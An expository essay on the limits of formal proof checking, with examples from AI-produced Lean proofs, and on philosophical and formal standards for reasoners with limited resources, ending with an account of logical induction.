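| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined |
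| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several independent kernels checked the exported proof |

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, described this statement before there was any proof of it.

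Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets authors add their own axioms, and an author who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line.

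So machines can meet a stricter standard of soundness than human mathematicians normally do, even for theorems that no human had managed to prove. But they meet it only for conclusions that come with a checked proof. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the repository for OpenAI's October papers that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

### Proving the wrong statement

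A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's last theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that leaves a statement true but trivial is worse. If an author accidentally assumes that some number is both above and below 3, every conclusion about that number follows, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

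Experts can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and as of November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the list would then lack a real one and the theorem would be false. But it is not evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

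A correct statement may also be weaker than the theorem people associate with it. Buzzard reports on Xena that, of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

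A partial check can still be enough, as a more recent case shows. In December OpenAI published six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the same overall shape as the standard sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers argue that there are infinitely many such spheres, while the Lean proof establishes only that one exists. One is enough to refute the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which held that there were none, but the claim that there are infinitely many still rests on the papers.

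### Premises about the world

A proof checker also can't detect false premises. If the owner of the cellar enters the ten beliefs into Lean, it will accept the proof of p10 even if the floor is dry, because the kernel can't check the beliefs against the actual hills or river.

Engineers meet the same problem when they prove that software works. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. The proofs were valid, but most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified software around the verified parts.

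Proving things about software also used to take too much work for most projects. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) discusses a retrospective reporting that the developers of seL4, a small operating system core, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. Langley expects language models to take over most of this work, since the form of a proof hardly matters once the statement is right. When proofs take less work, people will have more time to examine the assumptions, but it will also be easier to prove things from unexamined ones.

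### Proofs that nobody understands

How a proof is written matters more to mathematicians, who read proofs to learn methods as well as to find out what is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Heawood could salvage something useful from Kempe's flawed proof because he understood it. For now, mathematicians can be more confident in the Riemann hypothesis than in most published theorems, but they can learn less from its proof than from Kempe's flawed one.

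This is one reason formalisation can be worth doing slowly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They warn that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, works on a smaller scale, using AI to formalise his own papers, which he says improves his research. An author who understands a proof is also well placed to notice if the formal statement is wrong.

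### Having no proof to check

A checker's strictest limit is that it is useful only to an agent that has found a proof. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems for the October release. Of the 372 results it obtained, 63% were full solutions, so it completely solved about 6% of the problems. That is impressive for problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, but if the model had asserted only what it could prove, it would have given no answer to more than 3,600 of them.

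## Which weaker standards fit a reasoner with limited resources?

A proof checker can confirm an agent's conclusions, but it sets no minimum for how many the agent should reach. A standard for agents with limited time and memory therefore has to specify which consequences of its beliefs an agent should draw, and these must be some but not all of them. A rule that requires only the easy consequences, the obvious candidate, tends to end up requiring every consequence, because long proofs are made of easy steps.

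### Minimal rationality

Cherniak starts from the fact that people successfully predict others' actions from their beliefs and desires. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes could plan this because he assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would infer that she had to rescue it.

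Cherniak argues that because predictions like Holmes's often succeed, the standard people actually use must lie between requiring nothing of believers and requiring them to take every action that their beliefs and desires make appropriate. Under the first standard, people believe whatever they would assent to, so Holmes could have predicted what his opponent would say, but not that she would run to the photograph. The second would require believers to draw every useful consequence of their beliefs. No human being does this, so Holmes would have had to conclude that his opponent had no beliefs at all.

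Under Cherniak's standard, an agent with beliefs and desires would make some, but not necessarily all, of the valid inferences that seem useful to it. It would also remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. It must also avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given its beliefs, because even an agent that behaved at random would sooner or later do something sensible.

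The argument rules out both extremes, but "some" could mean anything from one inference to nearly all of them. Daniel Dennett had already raised this difficulty in 1971, asking what could justify any particular passing grade below perfection. Cherniak replies that the agent's psychology determines the grade. That includes how hard the agent finds different inferences, which experiments on modus ponens and modus tollens measure in people. It also includes how the agent's memory works. Someone who has in mind both that trumpet music angers their landlord and that they are playing a trumpet now should conclude that their playing will anger the landlord, and it would be very strange if they didn't. If they had learned about the landlord months ago and didn't recall it while playing, missing that conclusion would be a more ordinary mistake.

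Cherniak's rule for reasoning well, as opposed to merely having beliefs, is to make all and only the valid inferences that are feasible and apparently useful. This excludes the useless inferences that Harman worried would clutter the mind. The rule also handles the cellar case, which was a problem for Dogramaci's proposal. The owner has no interest in p2 for its own sake, but the inference from the ten beliefs to p10 is useful as a whole, so the owner should make it if they can.

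Because the standard depends on the agent, a weaker reasoner faces a lower one. That seems right for assigning blame but less helpful for deciding which reasoners to rely on.

### Are any inferences compulsory?

In 1981 Cherniak left open whether every believer must be able to make the most obvious inferences. According to Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* (2001), Cherniak later accepted that there could be creatures who find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. They might do advanced logic but be unable to infer A from "A and B".

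Evnine thinks no rational creature could be like that, and argues from what any rational creature must be able to do. It must be able to hold a theory, in the modest sense of having a view about some part of the world. This means taking several propositions together as a unit. The unit is defined by its members, so anyone who grasps it must be able to infer each member from the whole and the whole from all its members, which are the ordinary rules for "and". A rational creature must also be able to make inferences and understand them. To do so, it has to see the conclusion as depending on the premises, which means having some notion of "if" that obeys modus ponens.

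The resulting list is short. Evnine leaves out the textbook rule that leads from A to "A or B", because many people reject it even after training, and people are the only clear examples of rational creatures. The conditions are also fairly demanding, because making an inference in Evnine's sense takes some understanding of what one is doing. A calculating machine that merely gained one belief on the basis of another would not qualify. An animal might therefore fail Evnine's conditions and still pass Cherniak's test for having beliefs, in which case the two standards mark different thresholds.

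The argument about theories seems convincing for creatures that have theories. But it establishes only that these creatures can make certain inferences. The owner of the cellar can use modus ponens too, so the question is how many times in a row a reasoner can apply it.

### Why "only the easy steps" fails

In 1960 Nicholas Rescher proposed a natural rule: anyone who believes two propositions also believes their obvious consequences, meaning those that take one, two, three or some other small number of steps. Evnine objects that the number of steps depends on which rules of inference are available, and suggests using the compulsory inferences to define what is obvious. Both versions face a more serious problem, which philosophers call collapse:

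1. Suppose an agent believes every obvious consequence of its beliefs.
2. Suppose C follows from those beliefs. Then C has a proof in which each new line is an obvious consequence of earlier lines.
3. The agent believes the premises, so it believes the first new line. It therefore believes everything needed for the second new line, so it believes that too, and so on to the end.
4. So the agent believes C.

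The second step works because logicians have found complete sets of very simple rules. If the agent's rules are incomplete, its beliefs will be closed only under what those rules can prove, which may still be far more than it could ever work out.

The cellar example uses only modus ponens. Suppose we require the agent to believe whatever is at most three steps from its beliefs. It must then believe p4. But p7 is three steps from p4, so it must also believe p7, and then p10 for the same reason. A limit of one step would have the same result. Now consider the agent that ran out of time at p6. It believes p6 and "if p6 then p7" but not p7, so it has broken the rule, even though we wanted the rule to excuse it. The step it missed was no harder than the five it had already taken.

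*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives the corresponding argument for credences. Suppose an agent may never have less credence in an obvious consequence of a sentence than in the sentence itself, and that it has credence 0.9 in the conjunction of its ten beliefs. Adding p2 to the conjunction is an obvious step, so the agent's credence in the longer conjunction must be at least 0.9. The same goes for adding p3, and so on up to p10. The agent's credence in p10 must therefore be at least 0.9, however many steps it takes to reach p10.

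Although "obvious" is vague, Skipper and Bjerring point out in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that the argument works wherever one draws the line, as long as the simplest steps count as obvious. They conclude that no stable closure rule lies between full omniscience and no competence. They also argue that three older proposals demand either too much logic or too little.

### Two early repairs

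In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested replacing logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. Roughly, a proposition is personally possible for you unless you know it is false. A personally entails B if "A and not B" is not personally possible for you, and your credences need to respect only these personal entailments. If you haven't worked out that the ten beliefs lead to p10, it is personally possible that all ten are true and the cellar is dry, so this standard allows you to have a low credence in p10.

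Hacking saw the danger of collapse and imposed no closure conditions, not even for modus ponens, so his theory makes no demands on someone who hasn't noticed that p2 follows from p1 and "if p1 then p2". He hoped to restore some discipline through bets against a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the agent. But as Ellery Eells replied in 1985, such a bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence that the agent hasn't noticed, so agents would count as rational as long as they failed to notice their own incoherence.

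Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal errs in the other direction. Garber gave the agent credences only in sentences relevant to the problem at hand, such as sentences about planets and forces for a physicist. The agent can also have a credence in "A entails B", which the theory treats as a simple sentence with no internal structure. A physicist can therefore be unsure whether a theory predicts some observation, and later learn that it does.

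This is a good description of how scientists discover what their theories imply. But the agent's credences must still be fully coherent within the smaller language. The cellar owner's problem involves all ten propositions, so the owner must be certain of p10 as soon as they are certain of the premises. Treating each conditional as a single unanalysed sentence would remove the premises' logical connection with p10, but also their connection with p2. Skipper and Bjerring object more generally that people fall short of omniscience for reasons other than a small vocabulary. The owner, for example, understands every word of the ten beliefs but hasn't finished working out what follows from them.

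### Impossible worlds, awareness and algorithms

In 1975, Hintikka tried to repair his possible-worlds model, which makes agents omniscient, by letting them consider worlds that look possible but aren't. For example, the agent that stopped at p6 might consider a world in which p1 to p6 and all nine conditionals are true but p7 is false. Since p7 is not true in every world the agent considers, the agent doesn't believe it.

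How competent this leaves agents depends on which impossible worlds we allow. Some philosophers require these worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical arguments. Agents are then omniscient about the weaker logic, and since intuitionistic logic includes modus ponens, they still believe p10 immediately. Others allow any impossible world, including one where p1 and "if p1 then p2" are true but p2 is false, so agents may be completely incompetent. If we require impossible worlds to respect only the obvious steps, the collapse argument applies to each world, and the worlds are no longer impossible.

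Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares impossible worlds with two other approaches, both developed by computer scientists. In awareness models, an agent knows a statement only if the agent is aware of it and it is true in every world the agent considers possible. In algorithmic models, an agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a statement, and the agent knows the statements that get a "Yes".

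A lack of awareness explains why people miss things that haven't occurred to them. For example, planners may fail to foresee a result of a military attack because they lack the idea of it. But it doesn't explain the cellar example. The owner has asked whether p10 is true, so they are aware of it, and p10 is true in every world that fits their beliefs. According to the model, the owner should therefore know the answer as soon as they ask the question.

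The algorithmic approach can exactly describe the agent that stopped at p6. Its algorithm applies modus ponens up to five times, outputs "Yes" for p2 through p6, and outputs "?" for the rest. Security researchers use such models for attackers who can decrypt a message only if they have the key. If we know what program an agent runs, the algorithmic approach is probably the most natural way to describe what the agent knows.

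However, these approaches only describe what an agent knows. They don't yet set a standard, because none of them by itself guarantees that an agent can reason at all. Halpern and Pucella discuss a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. The list could contain p10 and the premises but nothing in between, or it could be empty. The theorem allows agents that consider no genuinely possible world, and ruling those out adds some constraints, such as that what an agent knows must be consistent.

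Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use games to make a related complaint. Either player can avoid losing at noughts and crosses by playing perfectly, and most adults can learn how. Nobody has found a strategy for chess and proved that it never loses, although the rules determine whether such a strategy exists. All the repairs so far can represent a player who knows the right strategy or one who doesn't, but they can't represent why chess is so much harder, because they contain no measure of difficulty.

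### Fragmented minds

Elga and Rayo want a theory of rational choice for ordinary thinkers, and begin with a puzzle for the standard theory. Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. Only seconds remain, and the answer is on a note within reach. Watson should obviously look, but on the standard theory he would gain nothing from the note, because a coherent agent is already certain of every logical truth. However, dropping the coherence requirement altogether would allow him to think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny.

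Elga and Rayo's solution gives an agent several sets of credences, each for use in different circumstances. Suppose you are trying to complete an English word that has four missing letters followed by M and T. You may know how to spell "dreamt" and still be stuck. They represent this with a table, in which your credence that "dreamt" fits is high in the row for situations where you have the word in mind and low in the row for situations where you don't. The credences within each row are coherent, but they may differ from row to row.

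Logical competence then depends on attention. An agent's credences must respect the obvious connections among the sentences it is attending to. An agent thinking about p1, p2 and the conditional that links them must see that p2 follows. To see that p7 follows from p6, it has to attend to those two. Every obvious step has to appear in some row, but no row has to contain them all, so the agent doesn't have to be logically omniscient.

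The theory also describes how thinking changes what an agent believes. Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

If Watson's credence in the sentence is above 0.05, the bet looks worth taking. But he can also think before betting. He sees that the first part of the sentence is true exactly when S is, that the last part is true exactly when W is, and that the middle part means S and W are not both true. He updates every row of the table after each discovery, and his credence in the sentence ends at zero, so he declines the bet.

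This seems much closer to how people reason than the earlier proposals are, but Dogramaci found a case where it is too demanding. Suppose you are thinking about whether the next card from a shuffled pack will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The probabilities are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for both. The theory requires you to have a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart" immediately. Elga and Rayo accept the criticism, and doubt that any neat definition of "obvious" will fit real people.

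The cellar example raises a similar problem. If the owner could attend to all ten propositions at once, perhaps by reading them from a single sheet of paper, the theory would require immediate certainty about p10. It avoids requiring omniscience only because people can attend to just a few sentences at a time. The standard therefore demands more of agents that can keep more sentences in mind, and a machine with a very large working memory would have to recognize many logical consequences immediately.

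### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring abandon closure rules and describe what an agent can reach by reasoning. They choose a set of inference rules R and a number of steps n. A set of sentences n-entails a sentence if one can derive it from the set with at most n applications of the rules in R.

Suppose R contains only modus ponens. With n = 3, the ten beliefs about the cellar 3-entail p2, p3 and p4, but not p5. They n-entail p10 only if n is at least 9. Increasing n never removes a conclusion. If the rules are complete for classical logic and n has no limit, n-entailment becomes ordinary entailment and the agent is omniscient again.

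Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment is not transitive, and the collapse argument depends on transitivity. The ten beliefs 3-entail p4, and once p4 is added, they 3-entail p7. But the original ten beliefs don't 3-entail p7, because it is six steps away.

Skipper and Bjerring connect steps with credences by using impossible worlds with no restrictions. Such a world is a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or inconsistent. The agent spreads its credence over the worlds, and its credence in a sentence is the total for the worlds that include it. Suppose our agent gives 0.9 to a list containing the ten beliefs, and 0.1 to a list containing the nine conditionals and "not p1". Its credence in p1 is then 0.9. Neither p4 nor "not p4" is on either list, so its credence in each is zero. These credences are incoherent, as we would expect from an agent that hasn't started reasoning.

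Reasoning adds sentences to the lists. In n steps, the agent may extend a list with sentences that the list n-entails, and the extended list keeps its share of the credence. With three steps, the agent can add p2, p3 and p4 to the first list, which raises its credence in p4 from zero to 0.9:

| Steps available | Conclusions within reach | Highest credence it can reach in p10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
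| 3 | p2 to p4 | 0 |
| 5 | p2 to p6 | 0 |
| 8 | p2 to p9 | 0 |
| 9 | p2 to p10 | 0.9 |

Skipper and Bjerring prove this in general. If A n-entails B and an agent has credence x in A, then the agent can reach a credence of at least x in B by reasoning for at most n steps. It can also become certain of any logical truth that has a proof of at most n steps. The theorem concerns what the agent can come to believe, so an agent that hasn't yet done the reasoning hasn't broken any rule.

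An agent with three steps could reason for another round. A second round would take it to p7 and a third to p10. This is the collapse argument again, but now each round takes time, so the result is harmless. But n has to be the agent's total budget of steps for a question. If n limited only the steps in each round, it would set no limit on an agent with enough rounds.

The number n also means little unless we know which rules the agent uses. Evnine's objection to Rescher applies here, since an agent with a rule that covered three links at once would reach p10 in three steps. Skipper and Bjerring deliberately leave R open so that the model can fit different reasoners, so anyone applying it to people or programs has to find out which rules they use. The count also includes only the steps on a successful route. If the nine conditionals are in no particular order, the agent may need up to 45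 checks to find the right ones, and an agent that chose badly could use all nine steps on sentences that don't help it reach p10.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago have raised a different objection, that the model describes what agents can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory shouldn't tell agents to make every inference within reach, just as it shouldn't tell them to collect every available piece of evidence, because most of those inferences and most of that evidence would be useless. That is reasonable, but it leaves the standard incomplete. An owner who badly needs to know about the cellar and has time for nine steps could meet it without doing any reasoning. Cherniak's rule fills this gap by requiring the inferences that are both feasible and apparently useful, and n-entailment gives a fairly precise meaning to "feasible". Together they imply that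 this owner should have worked out p10, while an owner with time for only five steps did nothing wrong by stopping at p6.

### Claims that come with their proofs

Artemov and Kuznets approach the problem from complexity theory. They agree that knowledge takes effort, and credit the logician Duc with an earlier system that labels knowledge with the number of steps needed to obtain it. But they object that this still describes only what an agent could know if it happened to choose the right steps. They therefore propose a test of the claims a theory of knowledge makes.

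Suppose a theory proves claims of the form "the agent knows F". The theory passes the weak version of the test if every such F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the claim. It passes the strong version if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from the claim.

They measure the proof against the length of the claim rather than the length of F, because a statement may contain no clue to its proof. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, but for centuries that line helped nobody prove it. By contrast, someone who claims to know the four-colour theorem and hands over the file of its proof in Coq, another proof checker, has supplied everything a computer needs to reconstruct the proof.

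Standard logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both tests. In these logics the agent knows every logical truth, and the claim "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. If such a logic passed the weak test, every valid sentence of propositional logic would have a fairly short proof, so NP would equal coNP. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Weakening the claim to "the agent could come to know F with enough effort" doesn't solve the problem, because the claim still doesn't specify how much effort is needed.

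Justification logic remedies this by including the reasoning in the claim, which takes the form "t is the agent's reason for F", where t records how the agent reached F. In the cellar example, t might be a list of instructions to apply the first conditional to p1, the second to the result, and so on for nine steps. A harder conclusion needs a longer t, so the length of the claim shows the difficulty, which ordinary logics of knowledge leave out.

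This standard suits someone who has to rely on an agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's psychology. A neighbour who says "the cellar will flood, and here are the nine steps" gives the owner something to check, even if the neighbour is forgetful. But the standard applies only to claims of knowledge, so a theory that never attributed knowledge to anyone would meet it. The polynomial limit is also generous, because it allows a proof as long as the hundredth power of the claim's length, which would be of no practical use.

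### Paying for evidence

Gathering evidence takes resources, just as thinking does. The owner, for example, has to find out whether it is raining in the hills. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) specifies the resources each piece of evidence requires, to work out what an agent could know with a given budget.

The budget could be money, the battery charge of a robot exploring a network of paths, or the time someone spends watching a stream of digits. The theory requires only that resources can be combined and that an agent can choose between them. The rules for combining them vary. Two journeys by the robot use the sum of the charge needed for each, but two observations of the same stream take only as long as the longer one.

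An agent has one budget of resources for supporting a belief and a separate one for challenging it. It can justify the belief if the first budget is enough to obtain supporting evidence that is compatible with all the consistent evidence someone could obtain with the second. When both budgets are very small, a belief needs only easily obtained evidence that agrees with other easily obtained evidence. Majer and colleagues suggest that this describes how unfounded claims spread on social networks. The owner might be justified in this weak sense after glancing at the sky, but not after a neighbour had spent an hour phoning people in the hills.

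However, the theory treats deduction as using no resources. Under one of its rules, if B follows from A, any budget that is enough to get evidence for A is also enough to get evidence for B. Suppose the owner can confirm each of the ten beliefs with one phone call. Ten calls are then enough to get evidence for p10 as well, and the nine steps use none of the budget. By the same rule, every logical truth that the system can prove requires the same budget, so a budget that covers "it is raining or it isn't" also covers the hardest of them, even though Majer and colleagues mention hard mathematical proofs as a case where evidence for a logical truth may take many resources to get.

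Skipper and Bjerring's model has the opposite gap, since it counts steps of reasoning but not the effort of gathering premises. A realistic budget would have to cover both, because an owner with one afternoon has to divide it between making phone calls and working out what the answers imply.

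## What can be demanded of an agent's guesses about what it has not proved?

An agent that has used up its reasoning budget may still have to act on a question it hasn't answered. An owner who has reasoned only as far as p6 must decide by nightfall whether to move the furniture, which depends on how likely they think a flood is. Skipper and Bjerring's model doesn't help, because it allows the owner a credence of zero both in p10 and in its denial. We therefore need a standard for guessing at answers that follow from the agent's beliefs but that it hasn't yet worked out.

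### A distant digit of π

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between two payments. One is the 10^100th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and the other is a certain 0.6. It is easy to write a program that would eventually compute the digit, but probably nobody could run it for long enough. Under the classical theory, an agent should compute the digit and choose accordingly, which doesn't help an agent that can't compute it. Most people would take the 0.6. The binary digits of π seem to be 0 and 1 equally often, so if there is no quick way to predict this one, a credence of 0.5 in each value seems right.

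In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call this uncertainty logical, as opposed to empirical. You have to look to find out what input a computer has received, but once you know the program and the input, you can work out the result just by thinking. The laws of probability rule out logical uncertainty, because an agent that obeys them is already certain of every digit of π.

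Hacking's remedy was to require an agent's credences to respect only the logical connections it has noticed. That permits a credence of 0.5 in the distant digit being 1, but it also permits 0.99. An agent that was almost certain of the digit for no reason would be unreliable on other questions too, so a useful standard must also limit the credences an agent may hold before it finds a proof.

### Good and Gaifman

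The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker condition. He later wrote about "dynamic probabilities", which change as a reasoner thinks. For example, a chess player might give a sacrifice a 60% chance of winning at first sight and 90% after ten minutes' analysis. The position hasn't changed, and the rules already determine whether the sacrifice wins against perfect play, so a coherent player would have had a credence of 0 or 1 all along.

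Good also distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which takes the effort of thinking into account. As Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), he discussed chess programs as one possible application. A program with two minutes left on its clock should choose its move differently from one with two hours.

In *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, Gaifman (2004) developed a rigorous way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic, motivated by the limits on what people can deduce. Gaifman also emphasised that people's credences shift with context. Similarly, in Elga and Rayo's later model, an agent's credence in a sentence depends on what else it has in mind.

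Forty years earlier, Gaifman had proposed a condition for generalisations. Suppose every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As someone checks these numbers one by one, their credence in the generalisation should approach 1. This condition is too much to ask, although it sounds reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method, even with unlimited time, can approach coherent credences that satisfy the condition for every such generalisation.

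### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues start from the Dutch book argument and limit who may bet against the agent. Their definition has four parts.

The first is a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. On day n, for example, it might release every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest, as an example, a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database, much as people now do with Mathlib.

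As in the Dutch book argument, the agent's credences are the prices at which it must buy or sell £1 tickets, but it now sets a new price for every sentence each day.

The bookmakers are traders, programs that decide each day how many tickets to buy or sell on which sentences, given all the prices so far. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The size of its trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make it switch from buying a thousand tickets to selling a thousand.

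Finally, the definition uses plausible worlds to value tickets on unsettled sentences. A world is plausible on a given day if it makes every sentence released so far true and follows the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". A trader exploits the prices if the net value of its trades, considered over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

The criterion is then that **a computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it relative to that process.**

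For example, suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. Before then, some plausible worlds make the sentence false, because the rules for "and" and "not" don't cover arithmetic. A trader buys one ticket a day:

| Day | Tickets held | Total paid | Net value in the worst plausible world | Net value in the best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
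| 1 | 1 | 50p | −50p | +50p |
| 9 | 9 | £4.50 | −£4.50 | +£4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | £5 | +£5 | +£5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | £500 | +£500 | +£500 |

The trader never risks more than £4.50, but its winnings grow without limit, so the agent is not a logical inductor. If the agent had raised the price to £1 on day 1,000 and kept it there, the trader's winnings would have stopped at £499.50, so this trader would not have exploited the agent.

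Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the process will eventually release "A or B" but will never settle A or B separately, and that tickets cost 20p on A and 30p on B. Ten of each cost £5. Once "A or B" has been released, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the tickets are worth at least £10. A trader that can keep making this trade exploits the prices just by detecting that they are inconsistent.

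The criterion also avoids Eells's objection to Hacking, whose bookmaker couldn't exploit mistakes the agent hadn't noticed, because it covers every polynomial-time strategy, including those with the right answers built in. For example, one trader buys tickets on the Riemann hypothesis every day, regardless of the evidence. An agent that kept the price at 50p after a proof came out would lose an unlimited amount to this trader.

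### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by describing one. The algorithm repeats four steps each day.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list. One more trader joins each day.
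2. **Cap their losses.** It makes copies of each trader with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. **Combine them.** It adds all the copies together into one large trader, giving the kth trader with a budget of £b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The weights shrink so fast that the combined trader can never lose more than £2. But if any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets.
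4. **Set the prices.** It looks for prices at which the combined trader's bets for day n can gain at most £1/2^n in any world.

Continuity makes the last step possible. Suppose the combined trader trades on only one sentence and buys 10 × (0.7 − price) tickets. It would buy two at 50p and sell one at 80p, so there is a price in between at which it does nothing, in this case 70p. With many sentences the trades interact, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist. At those prices the trader buys only tickets that cost the full £1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by trying one set after another.

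The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or £1, over all days. So it doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

If traders' strategies did not have to be continuous, there might be no suitable price. For example, a sentence might say that its own price today is below 50p. If the price is below 50p, the sentence is true and the ticket is underpriced. Otherwise the sentence is false and the ticket is worthless. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50p would always profit. A continuous trader has to reduce its trades gradually as the price nears 50p, and a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50p.

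### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that researchers have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm around only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something general about reasoning, since nobody had to add those ten by hand.

The simplest result is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40p and 60p, a trader could make 20p each time by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent if the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent, which means that theorems are priced at £1, their negations are priced at zero, and all the laws of probability hold. A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience, but only as time goes to infinity.

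Logical inductors learn patterns before the proofs arrive. This makes them better than a slow program that searches for proofs and raises the price of each theorem when it finds one, though that program would also get the theorems right eventually. If a polynomial-time program can write out an endless list of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches £1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for any particular input by running the program, which may take centuries. The inductor learns to expect 0, 1 or 2 without waiting. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying tickets at 95p or less, hold each until the proof came out, and make a profit of at least 5p every time.

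Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one before checking it.

The inductor also learns how sentences constrain each other. Even if it cannot predict whether the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 for a given input, its prices for the three possibilities eventually add up to about £1. Elga and Rayo required agents to respect such connections immediately when they are obvious. A logical inductor eventually respects even those that are far from obvious, as long as a polynomial-time program can list them.

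Another theorem covers lists of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out and that the deductive process will eventually settle. If a fraction p of the sentences are true, and no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can pick out a subset with a different fraction, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For example, if distant decimal digits of π really are that hard to predict, the inductor's credence that a given one is a 7 approaches 0.1. When the inductor later has time to compute the digit, its credence moves to 0 or 1.

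Another theorem concerns calibration. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the sentences to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true. Suppose a logical inductor gives infinitely many sentences on such a list a credence between 0.75 and 0.85. If the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%.

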